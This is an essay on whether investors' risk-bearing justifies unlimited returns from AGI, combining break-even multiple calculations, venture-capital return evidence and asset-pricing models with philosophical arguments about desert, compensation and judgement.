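# Investor Risk and Limits on Financial Claims to AGI Windfalls

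## What investors own and why AGI puts their claim in question

Investors who buy shares in a company own part of whatever it later earns, and they may lose everything they paid. People usually defend shareholders' profits on the grounds that they took this risk. That defence would be much harder to apply to profits from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. A company that owned such a system might collect a noticeable share of everything the world produces. Its shareholders would then receive a windfall, meaning gains far larger than they needed to expect in order to invest.

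AI companies have already had to decide how much their investors may receive. From 2019 to 2025 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), the company raised $81 billion at $83 a share, which implied a total value of about $1.5 trillion. A day later, with the shares at about $85, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the value at about $1.1 trillion. These figures imply roughly 18 billion and 13 billion shares, so the reports were presumably counting different shares. At either valuation, early investors have made a great deal of money, and AGI could multiply their gains.

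### Debt, equity and the residual claim

A company can raise money by borrowing it or by selling part of itself. Borrowing creates debt. Someone who lends $10 million at 8 percent expects $800,000 a year and then the $10 million back, but no more than that however well the company does. Selling part of the company creates equity, in the form of shares, which come with no promised payment. The company first pays everyone with a fixed claim, such as employees, suppliers, lenders and the tax office. Shareholders own what is left, and their right to it is called the residual claim.

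The amount left for shareholders rises and falls much more sharply than revenue. A firm with $100 million of revenue and $90 million of bills has $10 million left for them. If the bills stay the same, a 10% fall in revenue leaves shareholders with nothing, while a doubling leaves them with $110 million, eleven times as much. In most firms, though, selling twice as much means hiring many more people, so the bills rise too. With AGI, they would rise less, because a company whose software does the work needs more chips and electricity to grow, but perhaps not many more staff. How much of the gain reaches shareholders then depends on how hard the company's rivals compete and how much chipmakers and power companies can charge.

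The economists Fama and Jensen (1983) argued that organisations separate risk-bearing from decision-making partly because both sides gain from specialising. Managers run the company, while shareholders supply money and bear the gains and losses, often holding small pieces of many companies. This explains well why the arrangement survives. It also means that a person can bear risk in the required sense without doing any work or knowing much about the company.

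Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but no more, however much harm the company does. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* says stockholders are not personally liable for a corporation's debts unless its charter (the founding document) or their own conduct makes them liable. If a company causes $50 billion of damage and has only $5 billion to pay with, its shares may become worthless, but its shareholders do not owe the other $45 billion. The same statute gives a corporation perpetual existence unless the charter sets an end date. A share therefore carries limited losses, has no cap on its gains, and does not expire.

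### Multiples and annual returns

Investors in young companies usually talk in return multiples: money received divided by money invested. A multiple of 100x means $100 back for each $1 put in. The multiple leaves out time, which matters a good deal. If an investment returns a multiple M after n years, the annual return r is the steady yearly growth that would have produced it:

r = M^(1/n) − 1

A 100x return equals 115 percent a year over 6 years, 58 percent over 10 years and 26 percent over 20. Even 26 percent a year for 20 years would beat nearly every professional investor's record. Any judgment of whether 100x is generous or stingy has to account for how long the investor waited.

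### Three outcomes for $10 million

Suppose an investor puts $10 million into an AI start-up worth $1 billion and so owns 1 percent of it. Over the next ten years, the company pays no dividends and sells new shares to other people, which cuts the investor's stake to half a percent. This dilution happens to almost all early investors.

| After ten years | Value of the company | Value of the holding | Return multiple | Annual return |
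|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company fails | $0 | $0 | 0x | total loss |
| Ordinary success | $10 billion | $50 million | 5x | 17% |
| Profits equal a tenth of world output | $120 trillion | $600 billion | 60,000x | 200% |

If the company that fails also leaves $300 million of unpaid debts, the investor loses the $10 million and pays none of the $300 million. Results like the ordinary success keep venture capital (investment in young, risky companies) in business. For the last row, assume that world output is roughly $120 trillion a year, that the company earns a tenth of this, or $12 trillion, in annual profit, and that it is valued at ten times its profits, which is not an aggressive figure. If the company paid out all its profits, the investor would receive $60 billion a year, or 6,000 times the original investment, for as long as the profits lasted. An ordinary share has no cap, so the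 same clause that gave the investor half a percent of $10 billion gives half a percent of $120 trillion.

The last row is hypothetical, but people who run AI companies have imagined similar outcomes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might bring a company $3 trillion in annual revenue and a valuation of about $30 trillion. A 0.5% stake would then be worth $150 billion, or 15,000 times the same $10 million investment. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei also warned in the essay of "personal fortunes well into the trillions" and the political influence that would come with them.

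Real returns so far are far below this. *Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a $7 billion Anthropic stake* (John, 2026) describes one of the better results from the Anthropic sale, a return of about 16x. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s VC Investors Aren’t Letting Go* reports that at least four venture firms stood to make 10x or more. Investors who back many failures need some large winners, so these very good but familiar returns do not by themselves show a windfall in the sense used here.

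Early investors in Anthropic could make 100 times their money in a world much like this one, but someone who bought at the public offering could hardly do so without something like AGI. Google was worth $23 billion when it went public in 2004 and about $4 trillion by early 2026, roughly 174 times as much, according to Semafor's *Pick your poison in the AI apocalypse*. To repeat that from $1.5 trillion, Anthropic would have to reach about $260 trillion, more than two years of world output.

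### Limits that a company can set

Returns on equity have no upper limit by default, but a company can set one. The Delaware Code lets a company's charter divide its shares into classes and set the rights of each class, along with any "limitations or restrictions" on them. A return cap is an agreed limit on what an investor can receive from an investment. Above-cap profits are the money that investors would have received without the cap and that goes to someone else instead. With a 100x cap, the investor in the table would keep $1 billion of the $600 billion, and the other $599 billion would be above-cap profits. The cap would not affect the investor's return in the ordinary success case.

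A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away a share of its profits above a very high threshold. It applies to the company's earnings as a whole, not to one investor's receipts. A warrant is a right to receive or buy additional shares if stated conditions are met. If a charity held one, its stake could grow when the company did extremely well.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this duty might lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic's seven cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their personal shares. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that the pledge is not legally binding. It also does not cover the holdings of Amazon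 and Google, which together are worth more than twice what the founders hold.

### The argument from risk

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave the usual defence in May 2026 while testifying in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft had put about $13 billion into OpenAI by early 2023, and its planning documents from that time gave a target return of $92 billion. Nadella told the jury that the investment had "worked out well because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). By then Microsoft's stake was worth an estimated $135 billion, as reported in Gulf News' *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*.

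Nadella was defending one investment and not stating a general theory. Spelled out as a general theory, and pushed as far as AGI would push it, the argument goes like this:

1. Investors bore risk: they put in money that they could have lost.
2. Bearing risk justifies a reward.
3. The reward it justifies is whatever the residual claim pays.
4. So there is no upper limit on what investors may justly keep.

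Step 1 is true of the early backers, even though their bet has since paid off. One Anthropic investor recalled in a podcast, cited by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that more than 20 venture firms had turned the company down. Critics of this step point out that investors were not the only people who bore risk. Workers may lose their jobs to AI, and bystanders may be harmed in an accident and, because of limited liability, not be fully compensated. If bearing risk justifies a reward, these people seem to have a claim too, even though they own no shares.

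Step 2 is a claim about desert, meaning that people deserve something because of what they did or the burdens they bore. The claim is less obvious than it sounds, because a person who bets the rent on a horse also bears risk, and few of us think the bet earns the winnings the way a day's work earns a wage. Defenders of investors need to explain how investing differs from such a bet, perhaps by arguing that investment pays for something useful.

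The argument depends mostly on step 3, because the first two steps fit a reward of 3x as well as one of 60,000x.

Economists would measure the reward for bearing risk by the risk premium, the extra expected return that investors require to hold a risky asset instead of a safe one. An expected return is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The premium needed to persuade someone to invest is finite, so an actual payoff can far exceed it.

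Defenders of step 3 can reply that the size of the payoff doesn't matter, because investors acquired the residual claim fairly. This reply appeals to entitlement, a claim to something acquired under valid rules or agreements, whether or not it is deserved. Philosophers add the idea of option luck, the outcome of a gamble that a person chose and could have declined. On this view, an investor who would have had to accept the loss may keep the win. Critics doubt that a bargain between an investor and a company can settle what everyone else has to accept. The legal scholar Kim objects to the rules themselves, arguing that treating shareholders as the only residual claimants is a policy choice that rests on profit alone and ignores other criteria, such as risk of loss and firm-specific investment. Return caps raise a more practical problem for step 3, since an investor who accepts a cap has agreed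 to bear the risk for less than the full residual.

If any of these criticisms succeeds, step 4 loses its support. That would not establish where the limit should be or who should get the money above it.

### Needed, deserved and agreed

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from conflating the return that was needed to attract the money, the return the investors deserve, and the return the parties agreed to.

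The answers can differ widely. Suppose the investor with $10 million would have accepted a return capped at 500x, but the company offered ordinary shares that ended up returning 60,000x. The capped deal, worth at most $5 billion, would have been enough to attract the investment, but the agreement gave the investor all $600 billion. Neither fact determines what the investor deserves. Conversely, an investor who misjudges the odds and accepts a 3x cap may have agreed to less than the risk called for.

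We can judge a return ex ante, before the outcome is known, or ex post, afterwards. California Insider reported that when Musk's lawyer remarked that $92 billion on $13 billion was "not bad", Nadella answered that one should write "'92,' or 'zero' or 'negative!'". His point about hindsight is fair, because nobody knew in January 2023 which of those figures would turn out right, and it is too easy to look at the winners and conclude that they ran no risk.

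But the ex ante view does not obviously lead to an unlimited reward. If we judge the investment by the odds Microsoft faced in 2023, we should use those same odds to work out how large a prize was needed to make it worthwhile. They don't justify handing over whatever the company later earns. The question of what return was needed is also the easiest of the three to put numbers on, because investors reveal something about their answer whenever they choose between a risky asset and a safe one.

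## How large a return a given risk calls for

Take an AI start-up that will either succeed or fail completely. An investor puts in $1 and, after T years, receives M dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise, so the average payoff is p × M. Suppose the investor requires an annual return of r on money put at this kind of risk. The dollar then has to grow, on average, to (1 + r)^T. The start-up is just worth backing when the two amounts are equal:

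p × M = (1 + r)^T

M = (1 + r)^T / p

M is the break-even multiple, the smallest payoff on success that makes the investment worth its risk. At 15 percent a year for ten years, $1 has to become $4.05 on average. A start-up with a 50 percent chance of success must therefore return about 8x if it succeeds, one with a 20 percent chance about 20x, and one with a 5 percent chance about 81x.

| Chance of success | 5 years at 15% | 10 years at 15% | 10 years at 25% |
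|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4x | 8x | 19x |
| 20% | 10x | 20x | 47x |
| 5% | 40x | 81x | 186x |
| 1% | 201x | 405x | 931x |

Long odds can justify very large multiples. If investors require a return of 15 percent a year over ten years, a 100x payoff breaks even if the company has a 4 percent chance of success. But the same calculation limits what the odds can justify. A 60,000x payoff, from a company whose profits equal a tenth of world output, breaks even at a chance of about 1 in 15,000, so an investor who thought the odds were better than that was getting more than the risk called for.

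Most start-ups have more than two possible outcomes, so an investor can multiply each payoff by its probability, add the results and compare the total with 4.05. For example, a 40 percent chance of 5x contributes 2.0 and a 10 percent chance of 21x contributes 2.1, for a total of 4.1. Because this exceeds 4.05, an investor who expects these payoffs from ordinary success doesn't need an AGI windfall to justify the risk.

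The chance of failure belongs in p, and r should cover only waiting and the risk premium, but venture investors often include the chance of failure in r too. *The risk and return of venture capital* (Cochrane 2005) mentions surveys in which they discounted start-ups' cash flows at 35 to 50 percent a year, well above the returns they went on to earn. Cochrane suggests that the "expected" cash flows may really be what happens if everything goes to plan. The arithmetic fits this explanation fairly well. Over ten years, a 35 percent rate requires a 20x return, the same as a 15 percent rate with a one-in-five chance of success. A 50 percent rate requires 58x, the same as a 15 percent rate with a 7 percent chance of success. Anyone who used 50 percent and then also divided by p would be counting the same failures twice.

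### Winners and the people who backed them

Suppose twenty investors each put the same amount into a different start-up with a 5 percent chance of returning 81x in ten years. On average one of them wins, and that investor earns 55 percent a year over the decade, while the twenty as a group earn 15 percent a year.

Venture capital data tend to overcount successful companies. A private company usually gets a new price only when it raises money, goes public or is bought, and successful companies are more likely to do these things. Cochrane imagines a world in which every company goes public once its value has grown tenfold. Every measured return would then be tenfold, whatever investors as a whole had earned. But the timing of the offerings would still be informative. If a tenth of companies went public within a year, the top tenth of one-year returns must be tenfold or more.

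Cochrane used this reasoning to estimate unobserved returns, with data on more than 16,000 financing rounds in 7,765 companies from 1987 to June 2000. About 21 percent of the rounds led to a public offering, 20 percent to an acquisition and 9 percent to failure, while nearly half were in companies that were still private at the end of the period. Investments that reached a public offering or acquisition returned 698 percent on average. After correcting for selection, Cochrane estimated an average return of 59 percent a year.

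Even the 59 percent average overstates how well the typical investment did. If one holding doubles and another halves, their average return is 25 percent, but someone who held them one after the other would have gained nothing. Cochrane's average log return, which tracks this kind of compound growth, was only 15 percent a year, about the same as for the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The two averages differ so much because outcomes vary widely, with what Cochrane calls "a small chance of a huge payoff". Investors in venture funds earned less than these figures, since funds often charge 2 to 3 percent a year in fees and keep 20 to 30 percent of the profits. The data end near the top of the dot-com boom, but Cochrane got similar results after dropping everything later than 1997.

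### Which risks earn a premium

Someone who backs a single start-up with a 5 percent chance of success loses everything 19 times out of 20. If a fund backs a hundred such start-ups and their outcomes are independent, it will have five winners on average and only a 0.6 percent chance of having none. With a thousand, its total return would usually be within about 15 percent of the average.

Because investors can shed this risk so cheaply, standard theory pays no premium for it. If a start-up's shares offered extra return merely because the company might fail, funds with many holdings would buy them and push up the price until the extra return had gone. Funds can't get rid of the risk that all their companies do badly together, as in a recession. Investors want a premium for that risk because the losses come when they are poorer and money matters more to them. The usual textbook formula is the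 capital asset pricing model:

r = safe rate + β × (expected market return − safe rate)

Beta (β) measures how far an asset tends to move when the market moves by 1 percent. Cochrane estimated it at 1.7 for venture investments. With a safe rate of 4 percent and a market premium of 6 percent, r comes to 14.2 percent, close to the 15 percent used above. Market movements explained only about 7.5 percent of the variation in an individual investment's returns. Nearly all the rest came from the company itself, and an investor could avoid most of that variation by holding many investments.

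So if an AI company was very likely to fail, that is a good reason for a high multiple on success, but not for a high average return.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. The venture returns Cochrane studied were 7 percentage points a year below what their market risk called for when measured in logs, but 32 points above it when measured as simple averages. Tiny Nasdaq companies showed the same pattern, so Cochrane doubted that venture capital was special.

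Owners of private businesses are a useful comparison because most of them have not diversified. In *The Returns to Entrepreneurial Investment*, Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen (2002) used a survey of what American households owned. About three-quarters of private business equity belonged to households with at least half their wealth in it, typically mostly in one company. On average, they earned no more than they would have on public shares. In theory, markets don't pay owners for a risk that other people can spread, but it is puzzling that so many owners take the risk without a higher return. Moskowitz and Vissing-Jorgensen suggested that owners might enjoy the work, be drawn to long shots, or overestimate their chances.

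Kartashova (2014), in *Private Equity Premium Puzzle Revisited*, repeated the exercise with newer surveys and found that the puzzle had disappeared. Private businesses earned considerably higher returns than public shares from 1999 to 2007, though the two were much closer in 2008–2010. Neither paper is much of a guide to AI investments, because venture capital made up less than 1 percent of the private equity in the earlier study, as Cochrane points out. They do show that returns can depend only weakly on the risk a particular person bears. An employee with all their savings in one AI company has taken a far bigger personal risk than a fund holding the same number of shares, yet each share pays them the same.

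### When nobody knows the odds

All of this assumes that someone can estimate p. The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), distinguished risk, where people can calculate the odds or estimate them from past cases, from uncertainty, where they can't. A champagne maker doesn't know which bottles will burst but knows roughly how many will, and can treat the loss as a cost of doing business. Someone launching a product without precedent has no past cases to go by. Knight thought true profit came from uncertainty, because insurance and competition turn measurable risks into ordinary expenses.

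The odds of a large payoff are especially hard to estimate for AGI. For a share to pay off hugely, AGI has to arrive, the company has to be among the leaders, rivals must not compete the profits away, and governments must let shareholders keep them. An optimist might put these chances at 60, 40, 70 and 90 percent, each given the ones before, for a combined chance of 15 percent and a break-even multiple of 27x. A pessimist might say 10, 10, 20 and 50 percent, which gives 0.1 percent and about 4,000x. Neither set of numbers is unreasonable, and there is no record of past AGIs to check them against. Investors should also be judged by the odds when they invested, and someone who bought in 2019 had much less to go on than someone who bought in 2026.

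Defenders of investors can argue that many people dislike betting on unknown odds, so investors may have needed a higher premium than a best guess of the odds would justify. That is fair, and one can allow for it by using a probability of success from the low end of the plausible range. An investor who assumes 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent needs ten times the multiple, which is still finite. Uncertainty can also make capital cheaper, because the people most willing to invest may be those who overestimate their chances. Knight suspected that business owners as a group lost money for this reason.

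### What a dollar is worth after AGI

The required premium also depends on whether an asset pays when its owner is rich or poor. Let w be the value of an extra dollar to the investor in a world where the AGI company has succeeded, compared with a dollar today, and let s be the annual return the investor wants just for waiting. The break-even multiple becomes:

M = (1 + s)^T / (p × w)

With s at 3 percent, ten years and a 5 percent chance, the required multiple is 27x if a dollar is worth the same to the investor as today. Suppose instead that AGI makes the investor ten times richer in any case. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, so w would be 1/100 and the investor would need about 2,700x. If AGI instead cut the investor's consumption by a quarter, and the value of an extra dollar fell with the fourth power of consumption, w would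 be about 3.2 and the investor would need about 8.5x.

In the most extreme cases w is zero. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) explains that a payoff is worth nothing to investors after human extinction, and perhaps nothing in a world where everyone can already have whatever they want. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* concludes that a bet on AGI only ties up money until its owner is dead or too rich for the payoff to matter. An investor who believed this would demand a huge premium on an asset that paid off only with AGI, and no multiple would be enough if w were exactly zero.

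The opposite view treats AI shares as insurance. Axios' *AI bubble fears leave Wall Street at odds with workers* (2025) reported that several people had joked about investing as a hedge against losing their livelihoods. *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* gives a theoretical basis for such hedging, arguing that innovation erodes older workers' skills and existing firms' profits, and that generations have no good way to share that risk.

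Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, applies this idea to a sudden jump in AI productivity that raises total consumption by half but cuts the typical household's by a quarter. AI companies' dividends grow when the household needs money, so the household pays more for their shares. If such an event has a 1 percent chance each year and never causes extinction, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3. If a fifth of such events caused extinction, the figures would be 20.5 and 12.0, because insurance has no value to a household that doesn't survive. Chen had AI agents write most of the paper, and the preface lists its flaws, including an incorrect proposition about households blocking AI development. The price comparison doesn't depend on that proposition.

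A higher price for the same dividends means a lower return, so on this view AI companies could raise money cheaply. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. In its model, the wealth people hold when AI arrives affects how much AI labour they control afterwards, so they accept lower returns to hold more wealth. But the insurance argument applies much better to someone who lives on a wage than to Microsoft or a venture fund, which have little need for the insurance themselves but can sell their shares to people who need it.

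Other models deal with the premium on the stock market as a whole. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) start from the $380 billion that the five largest American technology firms spent on capital investment in 2025 and ask how large a productivity boom would justify the spending now planned. In their model, the premium on shares rises by about 3 percentage points and the safe rate by about half a point. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the premium rises from 6 percent to over 20 percent while the safe rate falls to near zero.

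Both results raise the break-even multiple. For the start-up with a 5 percent chance and a beta of 1.7, Wachter and Wachter's increases would lift r from 15 to about 21 percent and the multiple from 81x to about 130x. A premium of 20 percent and a safe rate of zero, as in Maresca's model, would make r 34 percent and the multiple about 370x. Both multiples are less than a hundredth of 60,000x.

Market prices do not yet show which view is right. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that expectations of explosive growth or extinction should raise real interest rates, since people who expect to be rich or dead have less reason to save. They consider share prices a poor guide because, as Chow and colleagues argue elsewhere, AI may raise future profits but raise the rate at which investors discount them by even more.

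Andrews and Farboodi studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when leading companies released major AI models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities. The fall was concentrated around 17 releases after which the AGI date predicted on a forecasting site moved earlier. Under the simplest account of explosive growth, yields should have risen. The fall could mean that investors expected slower growth or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. It would also fit Maresca's model, in which AI shifts wealth away from the people who set the price of safe bonds. Neither the S&P 500 nor the chipmaker Nvidia's stock showed a clear response.

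Share returns offer some evidence against the insurance view. In *AI Premium*, Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu (2026) measured AI use from records covering about 2 percent of the world's monthly total. Shares that tended to rise with AI use later returned 0.64 percent a week more than shares that did not, or roughly 39 percent a year if the gap lasted. An asset that works as insurance should earn less than other assets. But these AI models have been widely used for only a few years, and if AI did better than investors expected in that time, AI-linked shares would have beaten the market whatever premium investors had required.

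### Gains beyond any plausible risk premium

Some gains are larger than any of these calculations could call for. Gains are beyond any plausible risk premium if removing them in advance would not have changed the decision to invest. To put it exactly, let X be the return multiple, which nobody knows at the time of the investment. Let V(X) be what that uncertain payoff is worth to the investor per dollar put in, allowing for delay, risk and the value of money in each outcome. The investor goes ahead if V(X) is at least 1. Gains above a level K then meet the definition if

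V(min(X, K)) ≥ 1

where min(X, K) means X or K, whichever is smaller. The word "plausible" requires this to hold on every estimate of the odds and the premium that a sensible investor could have had at the time.

Suppose an investor requires 15 percent a year over ten years, or 4.05x in total, and sees a 15 percent chance of 5x, a 4.9 percent chance of 30x and a 0.1 percent chance of 60,000x from AGI. The first two outcomes contribute 2.22x to the expected return, so AGI must contribute the other 1.83x, which requires a payoff of about 1,830x at a chance of 1 in 1,000. The remaining 97 percent of the 60,000x is more than the investor needs as compensation for the risk. If the chance of AGI success were 1 in 10,000, the required payoff would rise to about 18,300x. At about 1 in 33,000, the investor would need the whole 60,000x, and at longer odds would not have invested.

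The answer therefore depends on what investors believed, and their planning documents are some of the best evidence. Microsoft had a target of $92 billion from its $13 billion investment, though it might have accepted less. But if an investor's own forecast met the required return without AGI, it is hard to argue that the investor also needed an AGI windfall.

A low value of money after AGI both strengthens and weakens investors' case for a large return. It raises the multiple they would need if they relied on AGI alone, but it also means they lose little by giving up part of an AGI payoff. If money were worthless to them in that world, losing the whole payoff would not have changed their decision to invest.

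A better objection comes from venture capitalists, who depend on rare, huge wins. Imagine a fund that puts $1 million into each of 100 companies. Sixty return nothing, thirty return 2x, nine return 15x and one returns 210x. After ten years the fund has $405 million, exactly 15 percent a year, and more than half of it comes from one company. If the fund had known that no company could return more than 100x, it would have expected $295 million, or 11.4 percent a year, and would not have invested. So none of the 210x return exceeds the premium, however excessive it looks next to the $1 million invested.

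This is a good reason to apply the test to everything a fund backs, using the odds it faced beforehand. If small wins were taken away one at a time, no single loss would change the fund's decision, yet eventually it would have no reason to invest. But the objection covers only the wins the fund was relying on. Suppose its best company built AGI and returned 60,000x, or about $60 billion. The fund needed $210 million from that company to make the portfolio worthwhile. Unless it had also been counting on a small chance of something far larger, the rest of the $60 billion had no bearing on its decision.

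Competition between investors is harder to deal with. If many investors see the same small chance of an AGI windfall, they will bid up the shares until V(X) is 1. Each buyer has then paid for the windfall, so removing any part they value would make the shares a bad purchase at that price. They might still have bought at a lower price, but the company would have had to sell more shares to raise the same money, at its existing owners' expense.

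How far this matters depends on when someone invested. More than 20 venture firms turned Anthropic down in its early days, which suggests that the price its first backers paid did not reflect every remote possibility. People who bought at the public offering, when the company was worth more than $1 trillion, may well have paid for much of what AGI could bring. An early backer and someone who bought in November 2026 could receive the same amount on identical shares after AGI, and most of that money might exceed any plausible risk premium for the early backer but none of it for the later buyer.

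## Whether bearing risk earns the winnings

An investor may deserve a return far larger than the one needed to persuade them to take the risk. Similarly, a nurse who would have worked for less can deserve the full wage, while a gambler who would bet only at long odds may not deserve any winnings. What people deserve depends on what they did or the burdens they bore. Anyone who says that investors deserve an AGI windfall therefore has to show that risking money earns a reward, and that the reward can be as large as the windfall.

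### Aquinas on partners and lenders

An early version of the argument comes from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas, who thought it unjust to charge interest on a loan. The owner of a house can charge rent and later take the house back, because living in a house doesn't destroy it. But drinking wine uses it up, so anyone who sold a bottle and then charged extra for the drinking would be charging twice. In *The Summa Theologica* (1947 translation), Aquinas treated money like wine because people use money by spending it, and he concluded that a lender who demanded interest was charging for something that did not exist.

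Aquinas thought that people who put money into a merchant's business were right to take a share of the profits. A lender gives up ownership of the money, and the borrower must repay all of it whatever happens. A merchant's backer still owns the money, and the merchant trades with it at the backer's risk. The backer may therefore claim "part of the profits derived from his money".

In this argument, the backer's claim to the profit rests mainly on ownership. The backer bears the risk because they still own the money, and the profit goes to the money's owner much as the fruit of a field goes to the field's owner. Aquinas did not treat risk as a kind of labour that earns a wage, and the phrase "part of the profits" does not specify how large a part.

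The distinction between partners and lenders was also hard to maintain. By the early seventeenth century merchants were using a "triple contract", a partnership that guaranteed the investor's capital and fixed the return. This worried theologians because an investor who could not lose money closely resembled a lender. Joseph Rickaby, whose translation appears in *Aquinas on Usury* (1892), added a note defending modern interest. He thought that a lender in a commercial society often gives up a fairly sure profit elsewhere and may charge for that loss. Aquinas had refused to let lenders charge for forgone profits because the lenders might never have made them.

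### Deserving something and deserving this much

Modern defenders of profit usually appeal to something the investor did or suffered, not just to ownership. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti describes several such defences in *Desert and justifications of the market*, the first chapter of a 2004 book. Some see profits as rewards for noticing misallocated resources. Others see high pay as compensation for hazard or a reward for a person's contribution.

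Anyone who argues that bearing risk earns the winnings has to explain why it earns that amount. In *Entrepreneurs, Profits, and Deserving Market Shares*, the philosopher John Christman (1988) relies on a proportionality condition, which requires a reward to fit whatever earned it. A student can deserve praise for a decent essay without deserving to hear that it is the best ever written. An investor can likewise deserve a reward without deserving $600 billion.

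Hirose's review of *Liberty, Desert, and the Market* lists further conditions that Olsaretti places on desert. Desert must not depend on whether people's motives were virtuous. An institution's rules must not wholly determine it, or people would deserve whatever the rules paid them. It must also be a value distinct from others, such as equality. Unequal desert must not come from unfair differences in opportunity, and the same standard must apply to everyone.

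### Compensation for the burden of risk

The most familiar argument treats risk as a cost that investors bear for other people's benefit:

1. The prospect of losing money is a burden.
2. People who take on a burden that helps others deserve compensation for it.
3. Profit is the compensation that investors receive.
4. So investors deserve their profits.

The claim that bearing risk earns the winnings clearly has some merit. A roofer who takes a dangerous job deserves more than someone doing equally skilled work on the ground. A saver who risks a house deposit on a company that later cures a disease has done more for the patients than one who left the money in the bank.

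The first premise isn't always true. Frank Knight, the economist who distinguished risk from uncertainty, thought that people try to reduce uncertainty but would be bored without it. Bee and Lazega (2024), in *Frank Knight and the paradox of uncertainty*, argue that Knight wanted uncertainty to be better distributed, because business gave a few people an exciting game and left most others with drudgery. A venture capitalist who loves the game bears less of a burden, and so has less to be compensated for, than a nervous saver who holds the same shares.

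The burden also depends on how much the investor can afford to lose. A stake of $10,000 is half the savings of someone with $20,000 and a millionth of a $10 billion fortune. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight observed that uncertainty tends to become more irksome as a person faces more of it, and that people differ widely in how much it bothers them. If the reward compensated for the burden, the small saver would deserve far more than the billionaire. But both would receive the same amount. The billionaire could still ask to be compensated for waiting and for giving up other investments, but an ordinary return on $10,000 would cover that.

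The argument is even harder to defend when two investors take the same risk. Suppose each puts $10 million, nearly everything they own, into a different AI company with the same odds of success. One company fails, and its investor loses their house. The other builds AGI, and its investor receives $600 billion. Both bore the same burden beforehand, so the argument implies that they deserve the same compensation. If anything, the ruined investor should get more, having also borne the loss, but the market pays that investor nothing.

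A defender can answer that the compensation was the chance of winning. Both investors received that chance when they bought their shares, so both were compensated and the loser has no complaint. I think this is the defender's best reply, but it makes the size of the winnings much harder to defend. Many other chances would have compensated the investors equally well. At the 15 percent required return used earlier, for example, a 5 percent chance of 81x is worth as much as a 1 percent chance of 405x. The investors might have deserved a chance with a certain value because they bore risk, but it doesn't follow that they deserved one with an unlimited top prize. If the winner may keep the whole $600 billion, the reason must be what the two investors agreed to.

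Limited liability also caps the investor's loss at the stake, and it seems odd that bearing a limited loss should earn an unlimited reward. The asymmetry isn't unfair in itself, because a small loss that is almost certain may need a very large prize to balance it, as the break-even multiple shows. But the prize needed is always finite, as long as the company has some chance of success and the investor still has a use for money.

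Extra money also compensates people less as they get richer. On the common assumption that the value of an extra dollar varies inversely with the square of consumption, someone whose consumption has risen a hundredfold already has 99 percent of the benefit that any amount of money could bring. Further billions may give them power, but can hardly compensate them for the anxiety of having invested.

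The compensation argument fits people who own a passive index fund, which buys every share on a list without choosing among them, quite well. They bear a modest risk of a general fall in the market and can deserve a modest return for it. Many of them wouldn't know that they owned an AI company. If that company's shares rose a thousandfold, they would have borne no greater burden than in an ordinary year.

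Olsaretti doubts that compensation is a matter of desert. According to Hirose, the objection is that the argument lacks an independent notion of desert. For example, we may think the roofer should get extra pay because the roofer would otherwise end up worse off than the worker on the ground. Equality then explains the extra pay without any appeal to desert. Someone who accepts this can still support compensating investors for their risks, but a person who cares about equality is unlikely to want to give them $600 billion.

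### A reward for good judgement

The philosopher N. Scott Arnold, in *Why Profits Are Deserved* (1987), based desert on what entrepreneurs achieve. Put in terms of AI investment, the argument runs like this:

1. The point of a market is to meet people's needs and wants.
2. Chances for profit arise when resources are in the wrong place, such as when too little money goes to a valuable technology.
3. People who judge this correctly and move resources make a profit, while people who judge it wrongly make a loss.
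4. People deserve the rewards that an institution gives them for serving its purpose.
5. So people who make profits deserve them, and people who make losses deserve those too.

The argument that investors earn their winnings through good judgment, rather than by bearing risk, deals better with unequal outcomes. The investor who received $600 billion may have seen something that the ruined investor missed. The people who backed Anthropic after other venture firms had turned it down were right about something important.

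One success is weak evidence of judgement, however. If 900 of 1,000 investors have no special skill and back a winner 5 percent of the time, while the other 100 do so 10 percent of the time, there will be on average 45 winners from the unskilled group and 10 from the skilled one. About four winners in five will therefore have no special skill. If everyone makes a second, independent bet, more than two-thirds of the people who win twice will still come from the unskilled group. A long record of success is stronger evidence, but an AGI windfall could come from a single bet.

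In the original example, both investors faced the same odds. If both knew the odds and chose sensibly, the ruined investor judged just as well as the winner. Arnold's defenders could argue that the odds were different, since the winner's company turned out to be better, but then they are rewarding the result and need a way to separate the part due to judgement from the part due to chance.

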